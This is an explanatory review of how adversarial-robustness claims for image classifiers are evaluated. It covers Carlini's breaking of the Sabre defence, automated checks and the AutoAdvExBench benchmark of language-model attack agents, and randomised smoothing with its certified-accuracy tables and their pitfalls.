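Some reported gains can be ruled out without running any code. In a May 2024 essay, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini criticised Sabre, a defence accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its developers reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at L∞ 0.5, but no classifier can exceed about 10% at that perturbation size.

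The published figures contained other warning signs, which *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) lists in more detail. PGD with 100 steps was less successful than a single-step attack. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Sabre's developers replied that the filter removes noise, but returning the input unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one they used. They also reported that attacks on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3 succeeded more than 70% of the time against ordinary adversarial training. The correct figure is about 11%, so the comparison made the baseline look far too weak and greatly exaggerated Sabre's lead.

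Carlini then attacked the code. The developers responded with a new version each time, and one small change to the evaluation was enough to break each version:

| Version | What misled the attack | Change | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | an unnecessary BPDA step replaced a useful gradient with a poor one | remove BPDA | 0% on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Second | a "differentiable" rounding step had gradients pointing the wrong way | add BPDA | 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
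| Third | rounding to eight levels made every gradient zero | skip the rounding while attacking | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | attack steps raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | reverse the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for the second version because the developers had not supplied one. The 79% on MNIST comes from rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. An earlier paper had reported 87% for this rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, accuracy fell to 0%.

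BPDA caused the first failure and fixed the second. When a step already has a usable gradient, replacing it with BPDA's approximation can discard information that the attack needs, so the evaluator should run the attack with and without BPDA and keep the lower accuracy.

The developers first said that rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had accidentally left it out of the released code. They later said that the fourth version, which had no rounding, matched their original experiments. Carlini found that the supplied attack raised this version's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%. The published figure was 93%, so this version could not have produced the original results. The developers' statements come from Carlini's account of the correspondence, but the code changes are public and anyone can rerun them.

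The year before, the same conference had accepted a similar paper, which reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded only about 30% of the time at an L∞ budget of 2.5, although no pixel value can change by more than 1. In both cases, a reviewer could have rejected the paper's claims by checking one point on a graph.

### Automated checks

Some of this work is easy to automate. For the Sabre paper, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot, and asked for one sign of a flawed evaluation. GPT-4 identified both the impossible accuracy at 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. The prompts directed it to particular figures or paragraphs, so this is only modest evidence that a model could screen whole papers. GPT-4 also read the accuracy at 0.5 as about 92.66%, where Carlini's essay gives over 60%, though both values are impossible.

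Auto-ART, a testing program Talluri released in 2026, checks for gradient masking before it runs its main attacks. It uses three signals: the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes under small amounts of noise. If at least two exceed their thresholds, the program warns that the evaluation may be unreliable.

Talluri reports that this detects masking in 92% of cases, which would be 11 of the 12 known examples tested. But Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 examples, so the method could perform much worse on new defences. The formula also treats a long gradient as the warning sign, while many masking defences have gradients near zero. The program would miss the third version of Sabre, because its gradient length would be 0 and it would have no sensitivity to noise, so at most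 one of the three signals could fire. On ten RobustBench models, the gradient signal alone flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, neither of which is marked as unreliable on the leaderboard.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do the harder task of writing the attack itself. The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defence. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences and another 24 from a course whose teachers had rewritten known defences to be short and clear. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the original images.

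| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

An evaluator who looked only at the exercises would have chosen the worse agent for real code. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the published defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 defences:

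| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

The agent could not get 20 of the defences to run properly. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Of the 31 defences that did run, nine contained a step with no obvious gradient. In one case the agent made up a gradient that just added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agent also never found the right fix when gradients existed but were misleading, which is the problem most of these checks are meant to detect.

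The attempts date from March 2025 and cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Talluri was still quoting the same figures in April 2026, but language-model agents have improved so much since these tests that the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

The benchmark's pass mark is also too lenient for checking small gains. An agent that halves a defence's accuracy has shown that the defence is weak, but exposing a small false gain like MeanSparse's requires a much more precise measurement. The agent would need to find nearly every adversarial example that a good human attacker could, on both the modified model and the original.

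## Votes that come with a guarantee: randomised smoothing

Even an attack that passes every check may miss some adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing can rule them out within a certain L2 distance of an image. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines the distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. Votes over randomly cropped or compressed copies have no such guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, after two earlier papers had proved weaker ones. At the time, no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images.

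### From a vote share to a radius

The method starts with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds an independent random number to every value of the image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let pA be the probability of the top class under this noise and pB that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

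R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

To see why this holds, suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies cross into regions where f gives another label. The proof looks for the worst f that is consistent with pA. The density of the shifted cloud, relative to the original one, rises steadily in the direction of δ. The shift therefore does most harm if all the correctly labelled copies lie on the side away from δ, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. In that case the top class keeps a probability of

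Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ). The top class stays ahead as long as its lower bound exceeds this upper bound, which gives the formula for R.

For example, with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A change of length 0.5 is two standard deviations, so in the worst case the top class falls from 99% of the votes to 63% and still wins. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, with an L2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image.

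The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R. For example, they construct a classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer, but whose certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples:

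1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on pA, by a method that overshoots the true value at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.99 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.58. With only 100 copies, 99 of which agree, the vote share is almost the same, but the bound drops to 0.91 and the radius to 0.34.

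Step 4 assumes that all the other votes could belong to a single runner-up, so even a class that leads by 45% to 20% gets no certificate. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class, so the simplification makes little difference.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This limit is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5, and certified accuracy is zero beyond it. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and reaching 5σ about 24 million. The limit can also reveal errors in tables. For example, one table by Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2.0, which is impossible with their settings. Their fuller table shows that σ should be 1.0.

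Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius of at least r. Since each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, Cohen and colleagues call their figures approximate and give a formula for a strict lower limit. At 99.9% confidence, this limit is about one percentage point below the approximate figure for 500 images and a quarter of a point below it for 10,000.

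### What sampling and abstention cost

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) points out. Most papers therefore certify 500 images or fewer.

More efficient confidence bounds can save much of this time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard procedure with a 2024 method that uses such bounds. The 2024 method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 changed by half a percentage point or less.

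Returning a label without a radius takes much less time. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% with 100 copies to 69% with 10,000, so few of the images it abstained on with 100 copies would have been classified correctly with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit abstention. The guarantee covers the vote over infinitely many copies. A change just inside the certified radius may leave the top class with barely more than half of those votes, so a system that counts only 100 copies will often abstain. A service that must always answer needs a larger margin than the certificate provides.

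### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise that smoothing adds. SmoothAdv, also from 2019, trains on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. A later approach puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise in one step. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f. DiffPure also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but it has no such guarantee.

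The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and returns an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjust each noise sample to increase the classifier's loss, denoise the result and train the classifier on it. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the best σ for each radius.

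| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | SmoothAdv, 2019 | Denoiser, ordinary fine-tuning | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 74.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 63.4 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 46.6 |

The first column covers the full test set. The last covers only 500 images, so its margin of error is about four points either way, and its small deficit against SmoothAdv at radius 0.5 is within that margin. The SmoothAdv column may also overstate that method's accuracy. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, measured 65.4% at radius 0.25 for a SmoothAdv network with σ = 0.25, almost ten points below the figure in that column.

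The rise since 2019 is larger on ImageNet. The middle column shows the best result at each radius from Horváth and colleagues' ensembles of three networks.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | σ used in 2019 | Three networks, 2021 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 0.25 | 57.0 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 0.5 | 44.6 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 1.0 | 28.6 | 40 |
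| 3.0 | 12 | 1.0 | 21.2 | 29 |

Much of the 2025 gain comes from a larger pretrained denoiser (552 million parameters) and classifier (87 million). The same denoiser with ordinary fine-tuning already certifies 68% at radius 0.5 and 59% at 1.0. The training method of Hedayatnia and colleagues scores nine or ten points higher, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so its advantage is uncertain. They also used only 10,000 copies per image, which limits the radius to 3.2σ and probably lowers their figure at radius 3.0.

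### A certificate for the wrong classifier

Lin and colleagues report much higher figures for their own method, including 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0. The method runs the network once, approximates its response to noise by straight-line extrapolation, and fits a simple probability distribution to the result. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of classifying 100,000 noisy images.

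The confidence bound covers the error from drawing those samples, but not the approximation error. The paper bounds the approximation error separately, but only for small variations in the logits and with an unspecified constant, and the radius doesn't account for it.

The network was trained without noise. In the paper's own table, smoothing such a network in the standard way, by classifying real noisy copies, gives only 8.4% accuracy at radius zero, compared with 85.4% for the new method. The certificates therefore cannot describe the smoothed network. They are unlikely to describe the plain one either, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has no robust accuracy at L2 0.5, so the new method's figures don't belong in a table of certified accuracies.

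The same comparison includes UCAN, a 2025 method with 74.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. UCAN uses asymmetric noise, but the formula for R assumes equal noise in every value, so a reader should check how UCAN's radius is defined before ranking it with the others.

### Guarantees without a vote

Deterministic methods need no sampling and never abstain. Some limit the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most that its output can move per unit of change in the input. If the top logit leads the next by m, no change shorter than m/(√2 · L) can reverse their order. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, collect CIFAR-10 results at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14:

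| Method | Year | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 2019 | 2M | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| LiResNet, with generated images | 2023 | 49M | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet, with generated images | 2024 | 49M | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| LipShiFT, with generated images | 2025 | 49M | 73.6% | 65.2% |

Menon and colleagues designed the transformer LipShiFT. They reduce its Lipschitz estimate according to the share of connections that training switches off at random, but justify this step only empirically, so the 65.2% may not be a strict guarantee.

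On MNIST, the usual deterministic results are for L∞, such as CROWN-IBP's 93.0% at a budget of 0.3. Smoothing also produces high MNIST figures, such as 99.0% at an L2 radius of 0.25 for the SmoothMix method and 92.0% at 1.25 for Hedayatnia and colleagues, but these guarantees cover much smaller L∞ changes. On a 28 × 28 image, an L2 radius of 1.25 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 1.25/28 ≈ 0.045.

### Ensembles of smoothed models

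An ensemble can serve as f, with the noise vote taken over its combined answers. Horváth and colleagues average the logits of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Each network reacts somewhat differently to the same noise, and averaging cancels part of this variation. If the reactions of any two networks have a correlation of ζ, an ensemble of k networks has

( 1 + ζ(k − 1) ) / k

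times the variance of one network. With ζ = 0.5, three networks reduce the variance to 67%, ten to 55% and infinitely many to 50%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Lower variance raises pA itself when the networks are right on average. Extra copies for a single network only make the estimate of pA more precise.

Ten networks need ten times as much computation as one for each noisy copy of an image, so a fair test gives the single network ten times as many copies. Horváth and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. "Consistency" is a training method that penalises a network when its predictions vary between noisy copies of the same image. The average certified radius counts each error as a radius of zero.

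| Training | Networks | Copies | Average radius | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 42.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Noise only | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 48.8% | 36.4% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 0% |

The ensemble gains over seven points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 with the weaker training method, but only 0.6 and 2.2 points with the better one, which also leaves the average radius almost unchanged. The accuracies at radius 2.0 are zero because 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 1.9. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, an ensemble of three Consistency networks reached 28.6% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, compared with 24.6% for one network given three times as many copies. Each test used 500 images,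 so the smaller gains could be sampling error. None of these comparisons includes the computation needed to train the extra networks.

Ensembles seem to help when compute is not a constraint. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 smaller Consistency networks and combined them into ensembles of five. At radius 0.5, average certified accuracy was 54.2% for the single networks (standard deviation 1.0 points) and 56.9% for the ensembles (0.5 points).

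They also reduce the computation needed to certify a radius chosen in advance. The procedure samples 100 copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, stopping once the answer is clear. Dividing the permitted error rate among the four stages keeps the guarantee valid. If the first five networks agree on a copy, the other five don't run. At radius 0.25, the staged sampling reduced the number of copies 55-fold. It also works for single networks, with savings of up to 34-fold, so a fair comparison between an ensemble and a single network should use it for both or neither.

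Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine five networks trained with different amounts of noise. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 and σ = 0.5, their best version certifies 25% of images, compared with 15% for their single network. But Cohen and colleagues had reported 22% for a single network of the same depth at the same σ, only three points below the ensemble. The ensembles also took about five times as long to run, and Sadig and colleagues did not test the single network with five times as many noisy copies.

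Their tables also contain some doubtful entries. One version certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. The limit at that σ is 1.9 (3.8σ), unless they used more copies or a looser error rate than usual. On a smaller dataset related to ImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.5, which is impossible by definition.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that taking five votes instead of one for each noise sample on ImageNet raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The extra votes concentrate predictions on the top class, which helps on easy images where that class is usually right.

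### Certified figures beside AutoAttack figures

On CIFAR-10, RobustBench's best L∞ model has 73.71% robust accuracy, while randomised smoothing certifies 46.6% accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.0. For several reasons, this 27-point gap does not measure a difference in robustness.

The certified figure is a lower estimate and the AutoAttack figure is an upper one, so the true accuracies could be closer together or in the opposite order.

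On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, a guarantee at L2 radius 1.0 also covers L∞ changes of up to 1/√3,072 = 0.018, or 4.6/255. Covering 8/255 takes an L2 radius of 1.74. Horváth and colleagues certify 25.0% accuracy at L2 radius 1.75 with ten SmoothAdv networks, so they also certify at least 25.0% at L∞ 8/255. CROWN-IBP, which is trained directly for L∞, certifies 32.24% at 8/255.

AutoAttack tests a model that gives the same answer every time, while the smoothing certificate applies to an ideal vote that a real system can only approximate by random sampling. If the system abstains on an input, that counts as a failure.

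Cohen and colleagues report accuracies of 61% at radius 0.25 and 22% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but these come from classifiers with different values of σ. With σ = 0.25, the accuracies at the two radii are 61% and 0%. With σ = 0.5, they are 55% and 22%. A table that lists the best result at each radius therefore looks better than the results of any single classifier.

Despite these differences, results can sometimes be compared when the norm and budget match. At L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained WideResNet has 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 62.8%. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy on the same images, which is 75.2%. The WideResNet is therefore more robust at this budget, unless AutoAttack overstates its accuracy by about ten points.

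On ImageNet, at an L2 budget of 3.0, the order can be reversed. Smoothing certifies 29%, while one model that Scionis and colleagues attacked kept only 15.5%. The 29% is a lower estimate of robust accuracy and the 15.5% is an upper estimate, yet the first is higher by almost three standard errors, even with a sample of 100 images. The smoothed system is therefore very probably more robust than that model at this budget, provided both received images of the same size. Image size matters because Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified L2 radius without making the classifier any better.
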